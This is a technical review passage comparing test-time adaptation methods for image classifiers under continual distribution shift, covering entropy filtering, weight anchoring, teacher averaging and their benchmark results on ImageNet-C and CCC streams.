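SAR applies the same entropy threshold, without the exponential weight, and changes how the model learns from the images that pass. A direct limit on gradient size is hard to set because the scale differs between models and corruptions. The entropy threshold removes some of the large-gradient images that *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* links to collapse, and SAR tries to make the model less sensitive to the rest. It looks for a *flat minimum*, a region where small changes to the weights barely change the entropy. Each step works as follows:

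1. The algorithm computes the entropy gradient g on the accepted images.
2. It moves the weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction g, which raises the entropy.
3. It computes the gradient again at this new point.
4. It returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

Suppose the entropy near a minimum is aθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum. Moving 0.05 away raises the entropy by 0.005 if a is 2, but by 0.5 if a is 200. Minimising the raised value therefore favours the flatter minimum.

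The paper added the parts one at a time to a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, on images sorted by class:

| Accuracy | Average of 15 corruptions | Fog | Elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 33.6% | 18.7% |
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6% | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| With the entropy filter | 31.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| With the filter and flat minima | 37.0% | 49.3% | 9.2% |

Filtering alone did not help on fog, whereas searching for flat minima turned a collapse into a large gain. Neither helped much on elastic distortion. A flat minimum does not guarantee accuracy, because a collapsed model also has gradients close to zero.

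*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to SAR², which also acts on the feature vectors. SAR² keeps an average feature vector for each predicted class and adds two penalties. The first discourages correlations between features. The second penalises the final layer for making a confident prediction from the mean of all the class averages, since a point midway between all the classes should not look like any one of them. The paper calls this second penalty *inequity*. It equals ln K minus the entropy of that prediction, where K is the number of classes, so it is zero when all classes are equally probable and largest when one class has all the probability.

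In a Tent run that collapsed on heavy noise, inequity grew faster and faster early in adaptation. Heavier corruption also raised inequity before the first update, which fits Nielen and colleagues' account that the imbalance begins in the source model.

When the same type of ResNet-50 went through the 15 corruptions in class order without a restart, SAR averaged 27.4% and SAR² 49.3%. *Adapt in the Wild* concludes that selecting samples stabilises early adaptation but lets biases accumulate later. The result is promising, but it covers a single pass, and ETA also looked stable on concatenated ImageNet-C. SAR² takes about twice as long as SAR.

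### Making the loss less greedy

Instead of rejecting images, a method can change the loss so that the model need not become certain about all of them. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, give the model a way to express doubt. They treat the exponential of each logit z as evidence for a class and define

S = Σ exp(z_k),  b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S,  u = K / S

where b_k is the belief in class k and u is the remaining uncertainty. The beliefs and u add up to 1, and COME minimises the entropy of this longer list. With ten classes, a logit of 3 for one class and 0 for the others gives 66% belief and 34% uncertainty. If the highest logit is only 1, belief is 15% and uncertainty 85%, so lowering the entropy can now mean moving further toward "don't know".

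COME also computes the gradient as if the length of the logit vector were fixed. This prevents the model from lowering entropy by inflating every logit, but all inputs can still move toward the same class. Most of COME's benefit comes from this constraint. With Tent on a vision transformer, average accuracy was 52.8% with ordinary entropy, 52.7% with the new entropy alone, 60.9% with the constraint alone, and 61.2% with both.

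Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's confidence:

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / (u₀ − δ)))

where u₀ is the source model's uncertainty about the image and δ is the largest change allowed. The limit has little practical force. Since u₀ is at most 1, with 1,000 classes the exponential is at most e^(−1000), so the limit is effectively 100% for every image.

COME's experimental gains are more persuasive. In one pass through the 15 corruptions without restarts, it raised SAR's average accuracy on the transformer from 30.4% to 65.1%, and Tent's from 59.8% to 63.2%.

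Ranked entropy minimisation (REM) instead hides progressively more of an image and trains the model to give consistent predictions across the resulting versions, with lower entropy when more of the image is visible. This favours predictions based on the image's contents over repeated predictions of the same class.

### Class-balanced memory

RoTTA trains on a small memory of recent images and limits how many can come from each predicted class. When the memory is full, a new image tends to replace an old or uncertain one from an overrepresented class. TRIBE similarly balances classes in normalisation, by giving each predicted class equal influence on the statistics.

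Both methods balance the memory by predicted class, not true class. If the model labels horses as deer, horses fill the places reserved for deer, and the memory still looks balanced. NOTE's memory also holds only 64 images, so it cannot include even one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, addresses part of this problem by storing one low-entropy image per predicted class and keeping the stored labels fixed, so that a drifting model cannot change them. With single-image batches and no scheduled restarts, OriTTA averaged 40.8% on a ResNet-50, against 27.3% for EATA, the next best method. OriTTA also resets itself when it detects collapse, so the memory may not account for all of the improvement.

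### Scores on the long streams

Lim and colleagues ran most of these methods on all 27 CCC streams:

| Accuracy | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | |
| Source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 17.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% | 20.9% |
| ETA with COME | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| SAR | 37.9% | 22.3% | 2.0% | 20.7% |
| RoTTA | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
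| **Vision transformer** | | | | |
| Source model | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 45.0% |

SAR is the only one of these methods to stay above its source model at every level. A recovery rule helps by resetting the model when average entropy becomes suspiciously low. At all three levels, however, SAR scored lower than Press and colleagues measured for batch statistics alone. The two studies used different code, but their source models score almost the same, so SAR's learning probably lowered its score overall here.

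COME made ETA much worse. Lim and colleagues blame ETA's lack of an anti-collapse mechanism, but plain ETA lacks one too, so this doesn't explain the drop. ROID with COME scored 0.12% even on CCC-Easy, about the same as guessing, which suggests a poor match between the methods or their settings. COME did help EATA on the recurring ImageNet-D109 stream, raising its average from 41.6% to 45.1%.

The ResNet-50 in these tests uses batch normalisation, but SAR was designed for group and layer normalisation, and COME's main results are on a transformer. The main transformer comparison on CCC includes neither method, so how well they would work in that setting is an open question.

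REM scored highest in that comparison on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard, its accuracy averaged 11.0% over nine streams, below the source model's, with a spread of ±9.9 points. Since accuracy cannot be negative, a spread that large implies that REM beat the source model on some streams and did very badly on others.

### Why confident mistakes get through

An entropy filter works only while confident predictions are more often right than uncertain ones. Suppose a model is confident about 400 of 1,000 foggy images and classifies 320 of those 400 correctly. The filter rejects the other 600, so the model trains on predictions that are 80% correct. Later, the model starts classifying most foggy images as geysers. It is now confident about 950 images but right about only 95 of them. With the same threshold, the filter accepts more than twice as many images as before, and 90% of them are misclassified.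 ETA's exponential weighting then gives the most confident mistakes the largest weights.

ETA's similarity test would reject many of the repeated geyser predictions. But if the model predicts little else, rejecting them stops nearly all learning and leaves the existing damage in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a stricter threshold would help. They ran Tent on snowy images, keeping only a chosen percentage of the images, those with the lowest entropy. Entropy still fell quickly, and accuracy rose briefly before the model collapsed.

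Newer filters add other tests of reliability. DeYO checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, and ReCAP looks at whether predictions are consistent in the surrounding region of feature space. Hwang and colleagues ran both, along with SaTeen, another recent method, on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and one image per batch. The model was never restarted on schedule:

| Accuracy | 1st: Gaussian noise | 3rd: impulse noise | 5th: glass blur | 10th: fog | 15th: JPEG compression |
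|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 29.5% | 25.4% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| SAR | 28.6% | 44.5% | 19.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| DeYO | 40.9% | 47.9% | 13.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ReCAP | 42.0% | 48.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| SaTeen | 43.2% | 47.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The three newer methods performed far better than EATA on the first three corruptions but had nearly stopped working by the tenth. EATA kept working, probably because its penalty holds the weights near their source values. Better selection therefore sped up learning but did not prevent collapse over the full run.

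### What filtering still achieves

Filtering helps in short runs. When the model was reset before each corruption, ETA averaged 51.9% error on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, compared with 57.4% for Tent, and trained on only about half the images. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, ETA's error was 54.5%, compared with 57.7% for Tent.

Rejecting unreliable predictions can also delay collapse for a long time. In tests by Press and colleagues, ETA beat the source model on CCC-Easy, where Tent collapsed.

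The strongest case for the filter is in methods that reset the model, where it has to keep updates useful only until the next reset. In the re-run by Lim and colleagues, RDumb's regular resets raised ETA's mean accuracy on CCC from 20.9% to 32.9%, and ASR raised it to 36.7%. Their best ResNet-50 result, 38.8%, came from combining ASR with ROID, which also selects the samples it learns from.

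## Does pulling the weights back toward the source model prevent collapse?

EATA selects images in the same way as ETA but also penalises changes to the weights, and it kept working on long streams where ETA collapsed. *Anchoring* of this kind limits how far a model can move from its source model, whatever it learns along the way. How well it works depends on what the anchor acts on and on whether the anchor stays fixed. Lim and colleagues ran five anchored methods on the CCC streams with a ResNet-50:

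| Method | Form of anchoring | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | None | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| EATA | Penalty on changes to important weights | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| CoTTA | Random restoration of single weights | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| ROID | Mixing with the source weights at every step | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| CMF | Mixing with an anchor that moves | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
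| PeTTA | Adaptive penalty and a loss on the predictions | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |

Only ROID and PeTTA beat the source model at all three levels. The methods also differ in their losses and in the weights they train, so the table can't show how much of each score comes from anchoring.

### EATA's penalty on important weights

EATA adds a second term to ETA's weighted entropy:

loss = weighted entropy + β Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

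Here θᵢ is one of the trainable scales or shifts, θᵢ⁰ is its source value, ωᵢ is its importance, and β sets the overall strength. To estimate importance, Niu and colleagues run the source model on Q unlabelled clean images, treat its top class for each image as the label, and average the squared gradient of the resulting loss L:

ωᵢ = (1/Q) Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

This quantity is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a common estimate of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Niu and colleagues compute it once, before adaptation, from 2,000 images, although 300 were enough for stable results. The penalty adds only 9.8 MB of memory for a ResNet-50.

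The penalty pulls each weight back with a gradient of 2βωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰), which grows with the weight's distance from its source value. If the entropy term pushes a weight with a constant gradient g, the two balance at a distance of |g| / (2βωᵢ). With β at 2,000 and g at 0.01, a weight with an importance of 0.001 stops 0.0025 from its source value, while one with an importance of 0.00001 can move 0.25. Since the importance comes from clean images, a weight that hardly matters for them can move far even if it matters a lot in fog.

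The penalty prevents collapse on a short stream. Over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, EATA did about as well without restarts as with a restart before each corruption, and its accuracy on clean images stayed close to the original level. But the penalty also slows learning. On four corruptions that Press and colleagues kept for tuning, accuracy fell from a peak of 47.1% with β at 100 to 44.0% with β at 2,000.

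The clearest counterexample is the vision transformer, on which EATA collapsed at CCC-Medium. If the penalty had merely been too weak, strengthening it should have brought accuracy back up toward the source model's 42.0%. Press and colleagues tried this, and accuracy got much worse:

| Penalty strength β | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA's accuracy with a vision transformer | 38.5% | 27.8% | 16.5% |

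They don't explain this result. The penalty itself may have become unstable, though this is only an inference. At each step, it moves a weight back by 2βηωᵢ times its distance from the source, where η is the learning rate, 0.00025. This factor equals ωᵢ when β is 2,000 and 2ωᵢ when β is 4,000. In plain gradient descent, a factor above 2 makes the weight overshoot its source value and land further away on the other side each time. Doubling β therefore halves the importance at which a weight becomes unstable. Momentum raises both thresholds but keeps their ratio. Press and colleagues also estimated importance from the first images of the corrupted stream, where the gradients may be larger than on clean images. Printing the largest values of ωᵢ would confirm or rule out this explanation.

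Press and colleagues compared EATA with the source model on CCC-Hard, using nine architectures. EATA was more accurate on all six convolutional networks but less accurate on all three transformers, including MaxViT (15.4% against 22.0% for the source model) and the original vision transformer (8.6% against 22.0%).

### CoTTA's random restoration

CoTTA trains a student network on the predictions of an averaged teacher. At every step, it restores each of the student's weights to its source value with a small probability, which Press and colleagues give as 0.1%. The share of weights never restored after n steps is therefore 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 5% after 3,000.

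CoTTA restores each weight once every 1,000 steps on average, the same interval at which RDumb resets the whole model. Yet CoTTA collapsed on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. Several differences between the methods could explain why their results differ so much, but no experiment here separates them.

Random restoration lets weights go longer without a reset, on average, than a fixed schedule with the same average interval. With a fixed reset every 1,000 steps, the time since the last reset averages about 500 steps and never exceeds 1,000. Under random restoration, a weight's chance of being restored doesn't depend on how long it has been adapting, so the time since its last restoration averages about 1,000 steps. Late in a long run, about 5% of the weights have gone more than 3,000 steps without restoration.

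The whole network also never returns to its source state. When CoTTA restores one weight in a thousand, the rest keep their adapted values, and further training may push the restored weight back toward a value that suits the drifted network. A full reset avoids this by restoring all the weights together.

The teacher could delay recovery further. In the algorithm that Wang and colleagues give for CoTTA, each step runs in this order:

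1. The teacher produces the pseudo-labels, averaging over altered copies of an image when the source model is unsure.
2. The student trains on them.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's.
4. CoTTA restores a few of the student's weights.

CoTTA thus never restores the teacher directly, even though the teacher supplies both the training targets and the final predictions. If the teacher keeps 99.9% of its own value at each update, then after CoTTA restores a student weight, the next update moves the teacher's weight only 0.1% of the way to the source value. The student keeps learning from a teacher that has hardly changed.

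CoTTA's training is also more aggressive. It updates every weight in the network, whereas RDumb updates only the affine parameters. Press and colleagues also ran CoTTA with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.00025 for RDumb. A fair test of restoration would keep RDumb's loss, learning rate and trainable weights, but replace the full reset of those weights with restoring a random 0.1% of them at each step.

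CoTTA does better on some streams. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream with four corruptions, its accuracy rose from 18.8% on the first visit to 37.2% on the twentieth, so random restoration can let useful learning build up. But that stream lasts only about 6,250 steps, compared with 117,000 for CCC.

### ROID's mixing with the source weights

ROID takes an ordinary training step and then mixes the result with the source weights. If uₜ is the change that training makes at step t, the rule is

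θₜ₊₁ = m(θₜ + uₜ) + (1 − m)θ₀

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* sets m to 0.99, a value inherited from ROID, so each step moves the weights 1% of the way back to the source model.

This rule puts a limit on drift. Write δₜ for the difference θₜ − θ₀, and suppose that no training step moves the weights by more than d. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives

δₜ₊₁ = m(δₜ + uₜ), so ‖δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ m(‖δₜ‖ + d)

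The model starts at the source, where δ₀ is zero. Applying the inequality n times gives

‖δₙ‖ ≤ d(m + m² + … + mⁿ) < dm / (1 − m)

With m at 0.99, the limit is 0.99d / 0.01, or 99d, for a stream of any length. The weights can approach it quickly, covering half the distance in 69 steps if all the updates point the same way.

Mixing suppresses random errors much more than consistent ones. If the updates have size d but point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the typical distance from the source settles at dm / √(1 − m²), or about 7d. When errors accumulate, updates repeatedly push the weights in similar directions, for example toward one dominant class, and can carry them close to the full 99d from the source.

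Limiting how far the weights can move does not guarantee accuracy, because some models within that distance may be inaccurate. In a linear classifier, moving the weights by at most 99d changes the logit of an input v by at most 99d‖v‖. If d is 0.001 and ‖v‖ is 1, the logit can move by at most 0.099, so a correct prediction with a logit of 0.4 cannot flip. If d is 0.01, the logit can move by up to 0.99, which is enough to flip it. In a deep network, a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so moving the weights the same distance can change the output far more.

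ROID, which uses this approach, scored 12.5% on CCC-Hard, compared with 0.3% for ETA. This is the best ResNet-50 score in the re-run for any method without resets or stored adaptations. But with a vision transformer, ROID scored 14.3% on CCC-Hard, slightly below the source model's 14.8%, with a spread of ±8.2 points over the nine streams. On the class-grouped CIFAR-10-C stream, its error was steady but higher than the source model's. ROID also gives more weight to confident and varied predictions and trains for consistent answers on altered images, so its good scores may not come entirely from mixing in the source weights.

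### CMF's moving anchor

Returning to the source weights also discards useful learning. CMF is designed to keep more of it by letting the anchor move. Lim and colleagues describe it as an extension of ROID that also updates the anchor with the current model, using an idea from the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

A moving anchor removes the limit on drift. As a simplified example, suppose ROID's rule is unchanged except that the anchor moves 0.1% of the way toward the current weights at every step. If each update has size d and points in the same direction, the model settles about 90d ahead of its anchor, and both then move away from the source at about 0.09d per step. Over the 117,000 steps of a CCC stream, they travel about 10,500d, compared with a limit of 99d for a fixed anchor. CMF's actual filter is more elaborate, but any anchor that keeps following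 the adapted model can drift this way.

The scores fit this account. CMF slightly outperformed ROID on CCC-Medium and on the recurring ImageNet-C stream, where it averaged 39.4% against ROID's 38.0%, so a moving anchor can preserve useful learning. But on CCC-Hard, CMF collapsed with both networks, scoring only 1.8% with the vision transformer. When Lim and colleagues reset CMF every 1,000 steps, its CCC-Hard score with the ResNet-50 rose to 15.0%, close to ROID's 15.4% on the same schedule. CMF therefore learns well enough over short periods but is damaged by what it carries forward over longer ones.

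### PeTTA's adaptive penalty and anchor loss

A fixed penalty has to be strong enough for the worst conditions, which makes it too strong for the rest. Hoang and colleagues designed PeTTA to strengthen the penalty only when the model has moved away from the source model. Like CoTTA, PeTTA trains a student and slowly moves an averaged teacher toward the student.

For each predicted class, PeTTA keeps a running mean of the feature vectors and compares it with the mean for that class in the source data. If μₖ is the running mean of feature k, and μₖ⁰ and σₖ are the source mean and standard deviation, then

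D = Σ (μₖ − μₖ⁰)² / σₖ²,  γ = 1 − exp(−D)

PeTTA averages γ over the classes predicted in the current batch. It then sets the strength of the weight penalty to λ = γλ₀ and the teacher's update rate to α = (1 − γ)α₀. With the values used for ImageNet-C, where λ₀ is 10 and α₀ is 0.001, the two settings change as follows:

| Distance D | γ | Penalty strength λ | Teacher's update rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
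| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00100 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.00090 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 0.00037 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.00005 |

PeTTA also adds an *anchor loss*, which acts on predictions rather than weights:

anchor loss = −Σ p₀(c) log p(c)

where p₀(c) and p(c) are the probabilities that the source model and the adapting model give to class c. In the two-class model, this loss pushes the logit by p₀ − p, which is zero only when the two models agree. Adding it to Tent's entropy loss would stop confidence from growing without limit. If the source model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6, the entropy push and the anchor push balance at about 0.82. The anchor loss does not correct the source model's mistakes, however. If the source model is on the wrong side of 0.5, it pulls toward the wrong answer.

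Hoang and colleagues tested the parts of PeTTA on their recurring streams. These are average errors over 20 visits:

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6% | 63.0% | 77.9% | 93.4% |
| Fixed penalty | 42.0% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 92.9% |
| Adaptive penalty | 27.1% | 55.0% | 59.7% | 92.7% |
| Adaptive penalty and update rate | 23.9% | 41.4% | 44.5% | 75.7% |
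| Anchor loss alone | 25.4% | 56.5% | 47.5% | 68.1% |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 35.1% | 42.9% | 60.5% |

The fixed penalty made almost no difference except on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10-C, the anchor loss alone produced 17.2 of the 19.8 points that the full PeTTA method gained. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it left the error at 56.5%, and PeTTA needed the adaptive parts to reduce it to 35.1%. Lowering the teacher's update rate mattered as much as strengthening the penalty. On ImageNet-C, the adaptive penalty did not help until PeTTA could also lower that rate.

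How the penalty measured distance between weights also mattered. On ImageNet-C, the full method had 60.5% error with a penalty based on cosine similarity and 70.8% with one based on squared distance. Adding EATA's Fisher weighting raised the first figure to 63.8% and lowered the second to 70.0%, so weighting the penalty by each weight's importance brought no clear benefit here.

PeTTA's error on ImageNet-C fell from 65.3% on the first visit to 59.1% on the fourth and was 60.2% on the twentieth, whereas RoTTA, which PeTTA builds on, collapsed. The trade-off for this stability is slow learning. In the re-run, PeTTA scored lower on all three levels of CCC than Press and colleagues measured for batch statistics alone.

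The formula for γ may explain part of this. In a ResNet-50, D adds up the shifts of 2,048 features. If each class mean moved by only 0.05 standard deviations per feature, D would be 5.1 and γ would be 0.99, so the teacher would almost stop learning. Heavy corruption of the inputs could cause shifts of that size even if the weights had not moved.

Besides the deployed model and its inputs, PeTTA needs the source feature statistics, which Hoang and colleagues estimate from unlabelled images like those used in training, and a small memory of recent images. They acknowledge that this kind of regularisation cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

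### When the source model is nearly useless

All these methods rely on the source model being a good place to return to. On CCC-Hard, however, the source model classifies only about 1.3% of images correctly. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* uses the term "blind anchoring" for pulling a model toward the source model at full strength, and argues that this is a basic flaw.

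The source model's 1.3% accuracy exaggerates the problem for methods that anchor weights, because it was measured with the stored normalisation statistics, which the corruptions make useless. When Press and colleagues kept the same weights but recomputed the statistics for each batch, accuracy on CCC-Hard was 6.8%. ROID pulls the learned weights toward their source values but uses fresh statistics, so its anchor is much better than the 1.3% suggests. The objection is stronger against methods that anchor predictions, if their targets come from the source model with stored statistics.

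The paper's own method, RMemSafe, builds on ROID and weakens the anchor when the source model is unsure. It computes a reliability score

R = 1 − H / ln C

where H is the entropy of the source model's prediction and C is the number of classes. R is 1 for a fully confident prediction and 0 for an even spread over all classes. RMemSafe multiplies a penalty on the distance from the source weights by R. It also uses R to control a filter that favours images on which the source model and the adapting model agree. When R is 0, the penalty disappears and the filter lets every image through, so the training loss no longer depends on the source model.

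On one CCC-Hard stream, R averaged 0.26, which weakened the penalty by a factor of 3.8. An R of 0.26 corresponds to a prediction spread evenly over about 166 of the 1,000 classes. The gate therefore lets through about a quarter of the penalty even when the source model is wrong 99 times out of 100. A second mechanism may also pull the weights toward the source. The settings include ROID's mixing factor of 0.99, and the published algorithm shows no gate on the mixing. If the code applies this factor as ROID does, the weights still move 1% of the way back to the source at every step, whatever the value of R.

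The gate accounts for little of RMemSafe's gain. On short CCC streams, RMemSafe beat ROID by an average of 1.05 points when both methods used the adaptive resets of Lim and colleagues. Adding the components one at a time showed that the gated terms contributed 0.04 points, while averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image contributed 0.89. Without resets, RMemSafe scored 13.4% on CCC-Hard and ROID scored 13.9%, so the gated method had no advantage where the source model was weakest.

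### Damaging the source model on purpose

A second experiment varied the quality of the source model directly. The researchers added random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, producing three versions with clean accuracies of 75%, 31% and 10%. They then ran ROID and RMemSafe, both with adaptive resets, for 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C.

The harm is measured as the rise in error divided by the fall in source accuracy, where a fall from 100% to 0% counts as 1. It was 12.92 points for ROID and 11.43 for RMemSafe. Over the range tested, ROID's error rose by 8.1 points and RMemSafe's by 7.2, a difference of less than one point.

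The gate can explain little of that difference. With shuffled classes, the average R fell only from 0.90 for the best source model to 0.82 for the worst, and with grouped classes from 0.77 to 0.74. The anchor therefore kept most of its strength even when the source model was no better than chance. RMemSafe also differs from ROID in its mirror-image averaging and in lowering the learning rate when the adapting model's predictions are uncertain. The paper assumes that these additions help equally regardless of source quality, but either could account for some of the gap.

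The worst source model was also more useful than its 10% accuracy suggests. Starting from it, RMemSafe reached 25.8% error (74.2% accuracy) on CIFAR-10-C with shuffled classes. This is probably because the noise changed the weights but not the stored normalisation statistics, and recomputing the statistics to match the weights repaired much of the damage. If so, the experiment never tested an anchor whose weights were no longer useful.

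### Sources that are confidently wrong

Entropy measures a model's uncertainty, so a source model that is confidently wrong gets a high reliability score. If Nielen and colleagues' source model was confident when it mistook fog for geysers, RMemSafe's gate would have kept the anchor active.

Shuffling the source model's 1,000 class outputs in a fixed way tests this weakness. The model's confidence stays the same, but its answers become wrong. In this test, RMemSafe with a ResNet-50 had an average error of 64.6% on CCC, about the same as ROID with resets (64.7%). With a vision transformer, RMemSafe was worse, at 54.4% against ROID's 53.3%. Each figure averages only three streams per difficulty level, so the small differences are uncertain.

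The test is milder than one with a truly misleading source model. The shuffle affected the agreement filter and the part of the penalty that compares the two models' predictions, but the penalty still pulled the weights toward the real source weights, which the shuffle did not change.

### Carrying a summary of the training data

An anchor could instead rely on images that the source model handles well. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses *dataset distillation*, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images designed to teach a network much of what the full set would. Its method, DO-ALL, does this once before deployment and stores the source model's predicted probabilities and feature vector for each synthetic image. Later corruption cannot affect these stored values because they are computed before deployment.

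DO-ALL works as an addition to an existing method such as ROID. At each step, it does the following:

1. It matches each test image to the synthetic image with the most similar feature vector.
2. It trains the model to reproduce the stored predictions on the matched synthetic images.
3. It blends each test image with its match and trains the model to give a correspondingly blended prediction.
4. It keeps the features of the test images statistically close to those of their matches.
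5. It looks for groups of weights whose latest change probably harmed performance on the synthetic images, and moves them up to 5% of the way back to their source values.

The last step makes the pull selective, unlike CoTTA's random choice of weights or ROID's equal pull on all of them. To estimate the harm from a change Δ in a group of weights, DO-ALL computes

score = Σ (gΔ + ½hΔ²)

where g is the gradient of the loss on the synthetic images and their matches, and h is a running average of squared gradients. The formula approximates how much the change raised that loss. A positive first term means that the weights moved in a direction that increases it.

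On the full-length CCC-Hard streams, Jang and colleagues raised ROID's accuracy from 13.2% to 15.5%, but the gains on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium were only 0.4 points each. On one pass through ImageNet-C with 5,000 images per corruption, DO-ALL cut ROID's error from 54.5% to 53.6% and EATA's from 58.0% to 56.6%. Of ROID's 0.9-point improvement on ImageNet-C, 0.5 points came from the training losses and 0.4 from the selective pull.

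The error also depends on which synthetic image is matched to each test image. With EATA, error was 56.6% when DO-ALL used the nearest synthetic image, 57.3% with a random one and 58.7% with the most distant one, which was worse than not using DO-ALL. This dependence could be a weakness on long streams, because the adapting model computes the features used for matching. If it starts to confuse horses with deer, a foggy horse may get a synthetic deer as its reference. The stored predictions for the deer would still be right, but blending the two images would reinforce the confusion.

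DO-ALL also relaxes the usual rule that the source data are unavailable. Someone with access to the training set must distil it before deployment and include the result with the model. With ten synthetic images per class, the ImageNet anchors take up 1.55 GB. One image per class worked nearly as well for ROID, at 53.7% error, but less well for EATA, at 57.8%.

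## Does a slowly averaged teacher stop errors or only delay them?

CoTTA, RoTTA and PeTTA all take their training targets from an averaged teacher, which slowly follows the student. A single bad batch barely moves the teacher, so the next targets are almost unaffected. But if the student keeps drifting in one direction, the teacher eventually drifts too.

### Why averaged teachers looked stable

The technique comes from semi-supervised learning, where some training images have labels that keep correcting the student. After each step, the algorithm sets

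new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

with β usually at 0.999. This removes random fluctuations very well. If the student's weights jitter independently around a fixed value, the teacher's jitter is √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times as large, or about 2%.

Short benchmarks seemed to confirm the stability. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reported that CoTTA reduced error on most datasets "without any signs of error accumulation". *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), however, argued that averaging every weight in the same way overwrites some that are important to the teacher, and proposed protecting them.

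In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested the belief that the framework inherently prevents collapse. They attribute this belief to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), but the survey also warns that pseudo-labels may become unreliable under severe shifts.

### How the source model's share fades

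Applying the averaging rule n times gives the teacher's weights in terms of the source weights θ₀ and every past student:

teacherₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ studentᵢ

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The direct share of the source weights is therefore βⁿ:

| Steps | Images, at 64 per batch | Share with β = 0.999 | Share with β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 320,000 | 0.7% | 61% |
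| 23,400 (20 passes of ImageNet-C) | 1.5 million | Effectively 0 | 9.6% |
| 117,000 (100 passes of ImageNet-C) | 7.5 million | Effectively 0 | 0.0008% |

The last two rows assume 5,000 images per corruption, or 75,000 per pass. Sójka and colleagues do not give the number, but their one-pass accuracy for Tent, 37.3%, is consistent with it. In *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026) measured Tent's accuracy at 37.4% with 5,000 images per corruption and 9.0% with the full 50,000.

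The source weights never vanish from the teacher, because each past student in the equation also consists of the source weights plus accumulated updates. But the pull toward the source weights fades. Suppose every step moves the student a distance d in the same direction. The teacher then settles βd/(1 − β) behind the student, which is 999d for β = 0.999 and 9,999d for β = 0.9999, and the student and teacher keep drifting at the same speed. Averaging therefore delays a persistent error by about 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Under the same updates, ROID's fixed anchor stops the model 99d from the source.

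Sójka and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which wrong pseudo-labels add noise to the student's updates, averaging passes the noise to the teacher, and the teacher's next pseudo-labels get worse. The equation shows that the averaging itself doesn't limit this process, but it doesn't prove that the noise must grow.

### Replacing the averaged teacher with a frozen one

Setting β to 1 breaks the loop because it keeps the teacher's weights at their source values. Sójka and colleagues call this an "intransigent teacher". The teacher's normalisation statistics still change with the incoming images, and the final predictions come from the student.

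They first tested two training losses without the restoration, memories and other safeguards of complete methods. The consistency loss, from CoTTA, trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on an altered copy of the image. The contrastive loss, from a method called AdaContrast, pulls together the features of two altered views of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. The table gives the students' accuracy on a ResNet-50, along with the study's scores for batch statistics alone at a batch size of 64:

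| | One pass of ImageNet-C | 20 passes | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Consistency loss, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency loss, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive loss, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive loss, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

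With averaged teachers, the decline began after only two or three passes. Freezing the teacher prevented it for both losses. With the consistency loss, the student still ended up no better than batch statistics alone, but the contrastive loss produced a gain of about five points on the long streams.

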